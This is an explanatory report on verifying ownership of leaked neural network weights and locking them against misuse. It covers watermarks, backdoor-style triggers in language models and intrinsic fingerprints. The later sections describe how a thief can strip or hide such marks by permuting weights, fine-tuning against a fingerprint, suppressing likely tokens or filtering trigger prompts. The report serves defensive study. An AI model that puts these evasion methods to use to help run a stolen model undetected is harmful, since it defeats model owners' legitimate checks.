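# Ownership verification and active protection for leaked machine learning models

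## What a model leak is and the two ways an owner can prepare for one

The owner of a machine learning model can prepare for someone copying it without permission by using two kinds of technical measure, ownership verification and active protection. Ownership verification is a test that lets the owner show that a suspect model derives from theirs, though it leaves the stolen copy fully usable. Active protection changes the model so that it performs badly for anyone who lacks a secret, a particular device or the permitted kind of data. On its own, it cannot be used to prove who made the model.

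### Weights, and what a copy of them gives a thief

The models in this report are neural networks, which use long chains of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them little by little, over a very large number of examples, until the outputs become useful, so the weights hold whatever the model has learned. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI".

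*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released models, lists three components of an advanced model: the training data, the code architecture (roughly, which operations happen in which order) and the weights. Running a finished model takes only the architecture and the weights, and the architecture is often public already. A copied weight file is therefore, in most cases, a complete working model. The thief needs none of the training data and repeats none of the training, which Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models*, describe as a matter of massive data, expensive hardware and often weeks or months of computing. RAND makes the same point about the most advanced models: the weights embody the developer's whole investment, and an attacker who obtains them can exploit it directly. ("Thief" here means anyone who holds the weights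 without the owner's authorization, including people who merely downloaded what somebody else had posted.)

White-box access to a model means being able to read and change its weights. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs, typically through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on somebody else's server. A leak gives the thief white-box access, but the owner may have only black-box access to the stolen copy. Xue and colleagues observe that this is because a pirate often runs the stolen model as an online service.

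### The miqu leak

On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a previously unknown language model, "miqu-1-70b", on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The same day, someone posted a link to it on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat reported on the speculation about its origin. The model used the same prompt format as models from the Paris company Mistral and did strikingly well on common tests, and one researcher wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

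The model belonged to Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model, in a version that was quantized and watermarked. Mistral had trained it from Llama 2, a model openly released by Meta, to start work quickly with a few selected customers. A watermark is a mark that the owner deliberately puts into a model to recognize it later. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model smaller and lets it run on cheaper machines. Seventy billion weights (the "70b" in the name) at the common 16 bits each would fill about 140 gigabytes. The files miqudev offered in *miqu-1-70b* were 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, so even the largest has fewer than six bits per weight.

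Mistral made little effort to get its model back. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to remove the files. Mensch instead proposed an edit to miqudev's page for the model, titled "Might consider attribution", which went into the page's revision history. When another user asked for the model's removal in the discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, one person replied that he would upload it again himself, and another that he was already sharing it by torrent, which has no central server to shut down. About a year later, Hugging Face still listed all three files.

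By then people had been rebuilding the model for some time. One user converted the compressed files back to a standard 16-bit format, which makes the weights easier to edit but does not restore the lost digits. Someone then used that conversion as the base for training a variant, *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, whose description openly calls the base a leak. Another user, wolfram, made *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* by cutting the 80-layer network into three overlapping runs of 40 layers (1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80) and stacking them into a 120-layer model with 103 billion weights. That model was still available in August 2026, with a one-line command for running it at home. Its page carries a mock warning that nobody should use it because it contains leaked weights, followed by the claim that no one holds copyright in weights and so no one can restrict them. This is a hobbyist's legal opinion, but it matters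 here because proof of ownership helps an owner only if a court, platform or customer will act on it.

Mistral publicly confirmed almost at once that the leaked Miqu model was its own, but the files kept working for everyone who had them. The case is poor evidence about watermarks, because in his statement, as VentureBeat quoted it, Mensch mentioned a watermark without explaining what it was or whether Mistral had used it to recognize the model.

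### Two events that people confuse with a leak

In April 2026, a few people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had restricted to selected companies because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), they gained access the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group located the model by combining his credentials with details from a data breach at the startup Mercor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the last step was guessing the model's web address.

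The Fortune headline *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses the word "leaked", but none of these reports describes anyone copying weights. The group sent requests to a model on servers it did not control, which is black-box access, and Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity reached beyond the vendor's environment. The operator of a hosted model can cancel the credentials or move the model, leaving the intruder with only the outputs he saved. Nobody could cut off access to the miqu files this way. Both cases began when a person at an outside firm who had legitimate access passed it on.

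Imitation is a separate matter. The imitator collects a model's answers and trains another model on them, a technique called distillation. Distillation also has ordinary uses, and developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, extended the accusation to six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said such campaigns markedly shorten development and cut its cost.

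An imitator trains a new model without ever having the owner's weights, so a watermark in the original generally does not carry over, as Xue and colleagues explain. They describe a scheme called DAWN that alters a small number of the answers the API returns to each customer, so that a model trained on those answers picks up a mark the owner can later look for. The agencies also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected imitators, but with the aim of making what they collect less useful. These defenses are for a model that the owner still hosts. What follows concerns only leaked weights.

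### Ownership verification and active protection

The main division in *Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is between passive verification and active authorization control. In passive verification, the owner tries to establish a model's origin after it has been pirated, by finding a watermark or extracting some signature from the model. Active authorization control makes the model perform normally for authorized users and very poorly or not at all for everyone else. According to the paper, the great majority of published work is on passive verification, and its table of active methods has 17 entries.

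Neither ownership verification nor active protection stops an employee from copying a model file. Active protection limits what the copy can be used for, so the description of active methods as preventing piracy in advance is slightly too generous.

*Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) starts from nearly the same split, between ownership verification and usage authorization, but divides usage authorization in two. Most earlier methods controlled who may use a model, for instance by encrypting the weights so that only the holder of a secret key can run it. The paper adds applicability authorization, which restricts the data the model may be used on, whoever the user is. In the paper's example, a company trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it to fail when someone applies it to teenagers.

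The miqu case shows why Wang and colleagues want to restrict data as well as users. A key protects against outsiders, but the weights were posted by an employee of a Mistral customer. If Mistral had issued that customer a key, the employee could presumably have posted it with the weights. Wang and colleagues name leaked keys as one of the problems that control over users cannot solve. A restriction on data would have remained in place after the key was posted, although a thief could still have made full use of the model for its permitted purpose.

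These categories blur at the edges, and methods can be sorted more reliably by whether they affect a thief who is never caught than by their names. Suppose a man downloads a leaked model and runs it privately on his office computer. If the model carries a watermark, it works for him just as it does for a paying customer, and the owner never gets a chance to test it, however good the test is. If the model carries a lock (a change that ruins its performance unless the user supplies a key), he gets bad answers from the first day and has to repair the model or give up. Ownership verification can deter him or lead to a penalty only if there is some chance of discovery, whereas active protection takes effect whether or not the owner ever learns of the leak.

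Eight of the 17 methods in the table by Xue and colleagues combine authorization control with user identities, giving each customer a distinct fingerprint so that the owner can tell authorized users apart. Such a scheme might have let Mistral identify which customer's copy had leaked. But the identity part alone changes nothing for a thief who stays hidden, so it belongs with ownership verification even when a method combines it with authorization control. Wang and colleagues use one training method for both protection and verification. It makes a model fail on chosen data, which restricts the model's use and also lets the owner prove ownership by showing that a suspect model fails in the expected way.

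Active protection has to be in the weights before they leak, because the owner cannot change a file on someone else's disk. The same is true of ownership verification, unless it relies on an intrinsic fingerprint, a distinctive property that the model already has. An owner can measure that property in her own copy after the leak and look for it in the suspect model. Any protection installed in advance has to be in the copy that leaks, so a watermark in customers' copies is no help if an unmarked copy escapes from the training cluster. The owner also has to consider early how much work installation takes, because some methods require training the model from scratch, while others need only fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a finished model. Xue and colleagues list this among their criteria for judging a scheme.

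### The retraining baseline

A locked model's scores with and without the key are a misleading measure of the lock's value. Even if the designer reports 95% with the key and 10% without it, a thief with white-box access can fine-tune the model on his own data and recover part of the performance the lock removed. He can also ignore the leaked weights and build a model by other means.

The second option sets the standard of comparison. The retraining baseline is the performance that a thief could reach with the same data and computing power but without the leaked weights. Write $F$ for the performance of the unlocked model, $B$ for the baseline, and $T$ for the best that the thief gets out of the locked weights after working on them. Without a lock, the leak improves his position by $F - B$. With the lock it improves his position by

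$$\max(0,\; T - B).$$

Suppose $F$ is 95%, $B$ is 70%, and the locked model scores 10% as found but 88% after some fine-tuning, so $T$ is 88%. The leak still gives the thief an 18-point advantage over training his own model, down from 25 points without the lock. If he could get no further than 70%, the leak would give him no advantage. Forcing $T$ down to 40% would add no protection, because he would already discard the weights and train his own model. A lock should therefore be judged by the gap between $T$ and $B$, rather than by the locked model's score before fine-tuning.

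The baseline depends on the thief as well as the model. A rival laboratory with good data and plenty of computing power has a high baseline, which leaves little for any lock to protect. A hobbyist cannot train a large language model, but he does not start from nothing, because he can download an open one. In the weeks after the miqu leak, that would have been Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had released openly. The Decoder reported that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral in most of the community's first informal tests. For most people who downloaded miqu, then, a perfect lock would have removed only whatever advantage it had over Mixtral.

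## How an owner tests whether a suspect model is a copy

An ownership test consists of a secret, a measurement and a threshold. The owner fixes a secret $s$ in advance, measures how closely a suspect model $M$ agrees with it, and calls $M$ a copy if the score reaches the threshold $\tau$:

$$m(M, s) \ge \tau .$$

*Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual secret as a probe, such as a matrix of numbers or a set of inputs, paired with the result it should give on the owner's model and its copies. A copy need not be identical to the original. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of tests for language models, counts a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial part of the other's learned weights, even after fine-tuning or quantization.

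An owner who sets the threshold too low will accuse innocent developers, while one who sets it too high will miss copies that the thief has modified. The false positive rate is how often a test identifies an independently developed model as a copy. For some of the methods below, the owner can calculate this rate from her own random choices. For others, she has to estimate it from a sample of other people's models, which is much less reliable.

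### Bits written into the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to watermark a neural network. Their mark is a string of bits, 256 in the main experiments, stored in one layer of an image classifier. The layer applies many small filters to its input, and a thief could shuffle these filters without changing what the network does. The owner therefore averages the filters into a list of numbers $w$, which stays the same however the filters are shuffled.

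The secret is a matrix $X$ of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies each number in $w$ by the matching number in row $j$, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In an ordinary network these signs fall at random. To make them spell out the mark, the owner changes the training. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and Uchida and colleagues add a second term to it:

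$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w), \qquad E_R(w) = -\sum_{j} \big[ b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j) \big].$$

Here $E_0$ is the ordinary loss, and $y_j$ is the sum for bit $j$ squeezed into the range 0 to 1. The added term $E_R$ is large when a sum has the wrong sign and close to zero when it has the right sign by a wide margin. The factor $\lambda$, which they set to 0.01, controls how much weight training gives the mark relative to the network's real task. Large networks have many solutions of nearly equal quality, so training can usually find one that classifies well and also carries the mark.

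The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images, against 8.04% for the unmarked one. Getting all 256 bits right by editing a finished network's weights, with no training on the real task, raised the error to 10.57%. Storing each bit in a single number instead of using the random matrix produced a visible bump in the layer's weights that could reveal the mark. Fine-tuning caused no bit errors in the mark, and neither did setting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero. Setting the smallest 80% to zero flipped two of the 256 bits.

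False positives are very unlikely. If a network's developer did not know $X$, each bit is a fair coin toss, because the rows of $X$ are drawn independently at random. An unmarked network should therefore get about half the bits wrong, and Uchida and colleagues measured 53%. The chance that it matches at least 254 of 256 bits is below one in $10^{70}$. However, reading the mark requires white-box access to the suspect model, which the owner often lacks.

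### Triggers with preset answers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, designed a mark that the owner can read with black-box access. It uses a backdoor, usually considered a security flaw, which makes a model give wrong answers to a few special inputs while behaving normally on everything else. The owner collects 100 abstract images that belong to no real category and assigns each a random class, so a swirl of color might be labeled "automobile". She adds two of these trigger images to every training batch of ordinary images, either from the start or while further training a finished model. To test a suspect model, she sends it the trigger images and counts how many get their assigned labels.

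On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in 10 classes, the two marked models gave the preset answer for all 100 triggers, while an unmarked model gave it for 7. With 100 classes, the unmarked model gave the preset answer for only one trigger. Marking did not reduce accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where the marked models scored 93.8% and 93.7% and the unmarked model scored 93.4%.

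The owner must show that she chose the triggers before she saw the suspect model, since anyone can send odd images to a model and record its answers. In the scheme by Adi and colleagues, she publishes commitments to the triggers, which nobody can read until she opens them and which she cannot change. Once she opens them, anyone who sees the triggers can train a model to remove their effect. A judge who keeps the triggers confidential solves that problem, and Adi and colleagues also sketch a protocol that proves a match without revealing them.

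### How often an innocent model passes

Suppose an owner has 20 triggers, each with one of 10 possible answers, and sets the threshold at 10 matches. An independently developed model has a 10% chance of matching each trigger, so it matches two on average. The probability that it reaches the threshold is

$$\Pr(K \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{\,20-k} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{-6},$$

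or about 7 in a million. A threshold of 5 would be far too low, since 4.3% of innocent models would reach it. With the threshold at 10, a real copy can lose half its triggers to later training and the owner still catches it.

These odds are for a single suspect. If the owner scans 10,000 models on a public site, she should expect about $10{,}000 \times 7.2 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.07$ false alarms. The chance of at least one is no more than about 7%, which is uncomfortably high if every match automatically leads to an accusation. She can raise the threshold, or follow any match with a second test using fresh triggers.

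The formula assumes that matches are independent, meaning that a match on one trigger makes a match on another no more likely. This holds if the owner draws each trigger's label separately and at random. Each of the suspect's answers then has a one-in-ten chance of matching her label, even if innocent models often respond alike to similar pictures. Suppose instead that she makes her 20 triggers from four images, in five slightly different versions each, and gives all versions of an image the same label. A model that matches one version will probably match the other four, so an innocent model can reach ten matches by chance if it matches the labels of just two images. The probability of that is about 5%, thousands of times higher than the formula gives.

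### Triggers for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts the trigger idea by briefly fine-tuning the model to give preset replies to a few private prompts. The name is confusing because the owner inserts this "fingerprint" on purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* that another paper calls the same kind of mechanism backdoor watermarking.

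In the test from *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the owner sends the suspect model eight private queries, and a single preset reply is enough to establish ownership. Applied to classifiers with 10 classes, that rule would flag 57% of innocent models. The rule is defensible for language models only because they choose from tens of thousands of tokens, so they rarely produce a particular odd reply by luck. If the probability were one in a million per query, the rule would give about 8 false alarms per million innocent models. But the owner does not really know that probability, because some replies are much more natural than others.

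An absurd reply is unlikely to occur by accident but easy for a thief to notice. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) looks for a middle course with a procedure called Perinucleus sampling:

1. A language model generates a prompt to serve as the trigger.
2. The owner's model, before marking, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the owner sorts the tokens from most to least likely.
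3. She goes down the list until the probabilities add up to a threshold $t$. The tokens so far form the "nucleus", the replies that the model would ordinarily give.
4. She picks a token at random from a short stretch just beyond the nucleus. This becomes the first token of the preset reply.
5. If she wants a longer reply, she lets the model continue with its most likely token at each step.

The preset reply is therefore unusual for the model but still plausible. Sorting the tokens by probability also limits how often the unmarked model would start with that reply's first token. Tokens beyond the nucleus share a probability of at most $1-t$, and the $r$-th is no more likely than those before it, so its probability is at most $(1-t)/r$. With $t = 0.8$ and the third token past the boundary, that is under 7%. This is too high for one trigger to prove anything, and the method is meant for large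 collections of triggers. The limit also applies only to the owner's unmarked model, because someone else's model might assign the same token a high probability.

Sun and colleagues do without fixed triggers. The owner picks a subject, such as medical diagnosis, and fine-tunes the model so that its concluding sentences on that subject follow patterns of meaning from a private list. A pattern might relate clinical evidence to a diagnosis in a particular way, while the wording and grammar are free to vary. Any ordinary medical question then works as a probe. Innocent models also write such sentences now and then, so the test has to count. From unmarked models the researchers estimated that at most 2.95% of responses match by accident. For 100 questions and a false positive rate of at most one in 1,000, a standard inequality by Hoeffding gives the threshold

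$$\tau = \left\lceil 100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\tfrac{100}{2} \ln 1000}\, \right\rceil = \lceil 2.95 + 18.6 \rceil = 22 .$$

This is cautious, since the exact binomial calculation with the same inputs gives a threshold of 10. Both calculations assume that the 100 responses match or fail independently. The test found the mark in all 57 combinations of marked model and condition that the researchers tried, with no false positives among the unmarked models. But the 2.95% describes only the models they sampled. If a competitor trained on textbooks that organize conclusions the same way, the competitor's model could exceed that rate, and the promised one in 1,000 would no longer hold.

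### Fingerprints that a model already has

An owner who inserted no secret into her model can still look for an intrinsic fingerprint by comparing the suspect model with her own. This can work because training starts from random weights, and separately trained models end up with very different ones.

A number-by-number comparison is easy to defeat, because a thief can rearrange the weights in ways that leave the model's behavior unchanged. HuRef, a method that Shao and colleagues include in their survey, compares combinations of weights that such rearrangements do not affect. Attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others, shows how this is possible. In its simplest form, two weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through their product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. A thief can multiply both by the same rotation $R$, which changes practically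 every weight, but

$$(W_Q R)(W_K R)^{\top} = W_Q R R^{\top} W_K^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top},$$

so the product stays the same. HuRef builds its fingerprint from combinations of this kind. A simpler method, PDF, measures how widely the attention weights spread in each layer and compares the resulting curves from the first layer to the last.

REEF compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. Two models may have different numbers of them, so a direct comparison is often impossible. Instead, the tester runs the same inputs through both models and makes a table for each, recording how similar every pair of inputs looks from the inside. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables after centering (subtracting the row and column averages), the score is

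$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\lVert K \rVert \, \lVert L \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two models see the same pattern of similarities and near 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. CKA stands for centered kernel alignment. HuRef, PDF and REEF all need white-box access to the suspect.

With black-box access, the owner can see only the suspect's answers. LLMmap and SEF turn the answers to chosen questions into lists of numbers and compare the lists. MET runs a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could come from the same model. TRAP searches for a strange string of text that makes the owner's model reply with a particular number, then checks whether the suspect gives the same reply. The string resembles a trigger, but the owner finds it instead of training the model to respond to it.

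Liu and colleagues call these methods similarity-based attribution and contrast them with keyed verification, which covers the inserted marks. The odds of a false positive are harder to estimate with similarity-based attribution. An owner who draws 20 random labels knows the odds of an accidental match, but to interpret a similarity of 0.8, she has to measure many unrelated models to learn how similar they usually are.

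### LeaFBench and the newest black-box tests

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench to make that measurement on a single set of models. The set contains 149 language models that descend from seven well-known ones. These models have 1.1 to 14 billion weights and cover 13 techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Some techniques change the weights, such as fine-tuning, quantization and merging with another model. Others leave the weights unchanged, such as new standing instructions or a document search that feeds the model extra text. The researchers compared each of 13 source models with all 149, for a total of 1,937 pairs, and used each test to judge which pairs were related.

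The table gives two scores. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is the share of related pairs that a test identifies when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs. "Gradient" is a white-box test based on the signals that would adjust a model's weights in training. ZeroPrint is a later method.

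| Test | Access to suspect | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | white-box | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | white-box | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | white-box | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | white-box | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| ZeroPrint | black-box | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| TRAP | black-box | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MET | black-box | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | black-box | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | black-box | 0.581 | 28.2% |

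The two tests that read the weights directly, HuRef and PDF, separated related from unrelated pairs without error for 12 of the 13 source models. For TinyLlama, the smallest, the AUC fell to 0.937 for HuRef and 0.877 for PDF. The four black-box tests in the original study did badly, and ordinary fine-tuning brought three of them close to chance, with AUCs between 0.505 and 0.542. The black-box tests also did badly when the source was a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions and gives more varied answers. For one Qwen model with 14 billion weights, TRAP scored 0.889 on the instruction-following version and 0.504 on the base version.

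Even the good results allow a false positive rate of 1%, which is about 1,400 times the rate in the trigger example. An owner who scanned 10,000 unrelated models at the 1% rate would get about 100 false alarms. The benchmark is also too small to establish a rate of a few in a million. Even testing 3,000 unrelated models with no false alarms would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

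Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce ZeroPrint in *Reading Between the Lines*. They argue that a model's answers lose much of the information in its weights, and that how the answers change when the question changes slightly preserves more of it. The method replaces a few words in a code-completion prompt with near-synonyms, measures how much the meaning of the reply changes, and uses the pattern of changes as the fingerprint. With 200 queries per model, ZeroPrint's AUC was only slightly higher than TRAP's, but it rose to 0.778 with more reworded prompts.

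Two other methods from 2026 have much higher reported scores, but on their own test sets. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions, so the wording of the reply doesn't matter, only the letter chosen from A to D. For each question, they pick an option that the owner's model is very unlikely to choose, then search for a prefix that makes the model choose it. The test sends 20 of these prompts to the suspect model and counts how often it picks the same letter. They stop the search early because a prefix that is optimized too far starts to sway unrelated models as well.

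This method reached an average AUC of 0.986, with perfect separation for three of the four source models. But each source faced a pool of only 19 to 25 models, of which 8 to 11 were independent, and so few innocent models say little about rare false alarms. The pools also seem to be easier than LeaFBench, since ZeroPrint scored 0.913 on them. The researchers do derive a formula for the risk of error. If copies and innocent models differ in their expected share of matches by at least $g$, and the threshold lies halfway between, then with $n$ prompts the chance of either kind of error is at most

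$$e^{-n g^2 / 2} .$$

For 20 prompts and $g = 0.8$ that is about one in 600. The formula assumes independent matches, as the researchers state, but no random draw guarantees independence here. They choose the unlikely letters deliberately and find all 20 prefixes with the same search on the same model, so an innocent model that matches on one prefix may well match on others.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* that a model's wording varies from one reply to the next, while the probabilities behind the wording are fairly stable. The owner cannot see the suspect's probabilities, but she can collect its replies and calculate how likely her own model would have been to write each token. She does the same with a few public models for comparison. A small trained network then estimates whether the replies fit her model better than they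 fit the public models. Across six source models, the AUC ranged from 0.822 to 1.000. On the same models, HuRef scored between 0.903 and 0.960, which was lower than on LeaFBench, while TRAP did better than on LeaFBench. At a false positive rate of 3%, the new method detected every copy of one source model but only 54% of the copies of another.

Black-box tests have improved, perhaps a great deal, but the scores above 0.9 come from small pools that the tests' designers assembled. If an owner can get the suspect's weights, a test that examines them is far more reliable than one that only queries the model.

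### Llama3-V

In 2024, a group of students at Stanford released Llama3-V, a model that takes images as well as text. They had derived it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an openly released model, without giving proper credit. Shao and colleagues cite the case as a practical success for intrinsic fingerprints, because a comparison of the two models' distinctive features exposed the copying even though nobody had planted a mark for that purpose. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the students acknowledged the violation and withdrew their model after public scrutiny, including a discussion on the MiniCPM project's GitHub page.

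This was a breach of license terms, not a leak, and the accusers had unusually good conditions. Both models were public, so anyone could examine the files. The accusers were comparing one particular pair of models, so a chance match was far less likely than in a scan of thousands. The students also admitted it, so nobody had to decide how much similarity is enough. Shao and colleagues mention a less settled case that rests on the similarity itself, in which several studies suggested that a well-known open model might derive from Qwen 2.5.

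### Marks that identify the recipient

A mark shared by all copies shows whose model leaked but not who leaked it. Uchida and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a different mark into each recipient's copy so that the owner can trace it. With their method, she could keep one secret matrix and give each customer a different string of 256 bits. When a leaked copy turns up, she reads its bits and looks for the customer whose string matches. An innocent customer's string agrees with the leaked one in about 128 places, give or take 8. The mark identifies only the copy, so a customer company would still have to find the employee responsible.

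Recipients can try to avoid identification by comparing their copies, which is known as collusion. Suppose two customers average their weights, a routine way to merge models. The owner's reading is a weighted sum, so the reading of the averaged file is the average of the two customers' readings. In the roughly 128 places where the customers' strings agree, the bit survives. Where they differ, the two readings roughly cancel, and the resulting bit is close to random. The averaged file therefore agrees with each customer's string in about $128 + 64 = 192$ places. This is still far above the 128 expected by chance, so the owner can identify both customers.

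Larger groups of colluders are harder to identify. If 25 customers average their copies, each customer's string agrees with the result in only about 149 places. Among 1,000 innocent customers, about five would score that high by chance, so the owner could no longer tell them from the colluders. This idealized calculation assumes that the copies differ only in their marks and that the marks are equally strong. Real colluders could also subtract one copy from another to find which layer carries the marks, then concentrate their tampering there.

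Triggers unique to each customer's copy are easier to defeat. Three customers can run their copies side by side and return whatever answer at least two of them give. When the owner sends the first customer's trigger, only his copy gives the preset answer, and the other two outvote it. This takes three times as much computation. An owner who expects collusion can also put a common mark in every copy. Averaging and voting both preserve what all the copies share, so she could still prove that the model is hers, though not which customers leaked it.

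## How ownership evidence is removed, evaded or disputed

A thief who expects an ownership test can remove the mark by changing the model's weights, evade the test by leaving the mark in place but having his service hide it from the owner's queries, or let the test succeed and dispute what it proves. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar line between removal and evasion, based on whether an attack modifies the model's parameters. Removal still works if the owner gets hold of the weights, but evasion does not.

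### Removing the mark from the weights

Fine-tuning can remove a trigger mark even if the thief isn't trying to. In *KinGuard* (2026), two passes over common instruction datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples completely erased the Chain&Hash scheme's mark and left Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable. Merging the marked model with another one quickly erased both marks. In *iSeal*, however, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four marked models on the largest of those datasets, and every Instructional Fingerprinting trigger survived. The two studies seem to have inserted the mark in different ways, so it is hard to predict how long a mark will last from the scheme's name alone.

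A thief who knows the method can do more damage. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, examined 11 trigger schemes for image classifiers. For 10 of them, the designers had tested against at most three of six known attacks. Each of the 11 failed against at least two of the six, and attacks adapted to each scheme broke all of them. The adapted attacks assumed a thief who knew how the owner generated the triggers but did not have the triggers themselves or the owner's training data.

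Marks that the owner reads directly from the weights have a different weakness, because a thief can rearrange a network without changing what it computes. The averaging in the scheme by Uchida and colleagues protects against shuffling the filters of the marked layer. But the thief can also shuffle the filters of the layer before it and reorder the marked layer's inputs to match. The network gives the same outputs as before, while the numbers in $w$ now stand in a different order $\pi$. For bit $j$ the owner then calculates

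$$\sum_i X_{ji}\, w_{\pi(i)} ,$$

in which the random numbers no longer line up with the weights that training adjusted to them. Each bit comes out right only about half the time, as in an unmarked network. This costs the thief no data, no training and no accuracy.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, undo the shuffling before they read their watermark by matching the suspect model's weights to the most similar weights in the owner's original. They also tie the watermark to products like $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, which such rearrangements do not change. In their tests on three models with 2 to 8 billion weights, the watermark survived shuffling, rescaling, fine-tuning and quantization. The owner needs white-box access to the suspect model and must have kept the original weights.

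An intrinsic fingerprint gives the thief no separate mark to delete, so he has to push the model itself away from its origin. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) considers a thief who knows the whole test and trains the stolen model on a combined loss,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{evade}} ,$$

where the second term penalizes resemblance to the original on probes that the thief made himself. On his own probes, the similarity score quickly fell toward −1. On the owner's private probes it fell only to a limited extent. For one model, Falcon3-7b, raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 10 reduced the similarity very little more but badly damaged the model's performance.

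*SELF* (2025) reports a similar result for a fingerprint calculated from the weights. A copy of Llama 2 remained recognizably close to the original even after fine-tuning had significantly degraded the copy. In both cases the designers of the fingerprint also designed the attack, so a more inventive attacker might do better. Still, removing the fingerprint looks difficult when the owner can examine the weights.

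### Hiding the mark from the owner's queries

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) studied a thief who has the weights of a marked language model and sells access to it through an API. He knows how the owner's method works, but not the random choices she made in using it. He has no other model of the same quality, since otherwise he would have had little reason to steal this one. The owner can only query the model. In this setting, Nasery and colleagues found four weaknesses, each shared by several of the ten schemes they attacked.

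Many schemes check for an exact preset reply, so a service running a leaked model can evade them by avoiding the model's most likely answer. Suppose the trigger is "What is the capital of France?" and the preset reply is "Paris". If the service discards the most likely tokens and picks from the rest, the reply may begin with "The", and an owner who checks only the first word will miss the match. But the reply may continue with "capital of France is Paris", which an owner who searches the whole reply will find. The service can therefore also block "Paris" and variants such as "paris" for the first several tokens. Or it can privately generate several continuations and suppress the word that recurs across them. Against Instructional Fingerprinting, with an owner who accepts the keyword anywhere in the reply, the simplest version hid the keyword for 38% of the triggers and the most elaborate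 hid it for 87.5%.

A thief can hide the owner's mark by suppressing the model's most likely answers. Doing this everywhere makes the service worse, because honest customers also want likely answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. A model assigns abnormally high probability to a reply it has memorized, so the thief can limit the damage by intervening only when the probability of the next token exceeds some threshold. The owner can't solve this by training the mark more lightly, because weaker marks are more easily lost in later fine-tuning.

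Some schemes use triggers that an automatic search has produced, and these tend to look like gibberish. The service can score each incoming message with a small language model, using the log-perplexity

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

which is high when the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are hard to predict from one another. It then refuses anything above a cutoff. A Llama model with a billion weights separated one scheme's triggers from real user messages almost perfectly.

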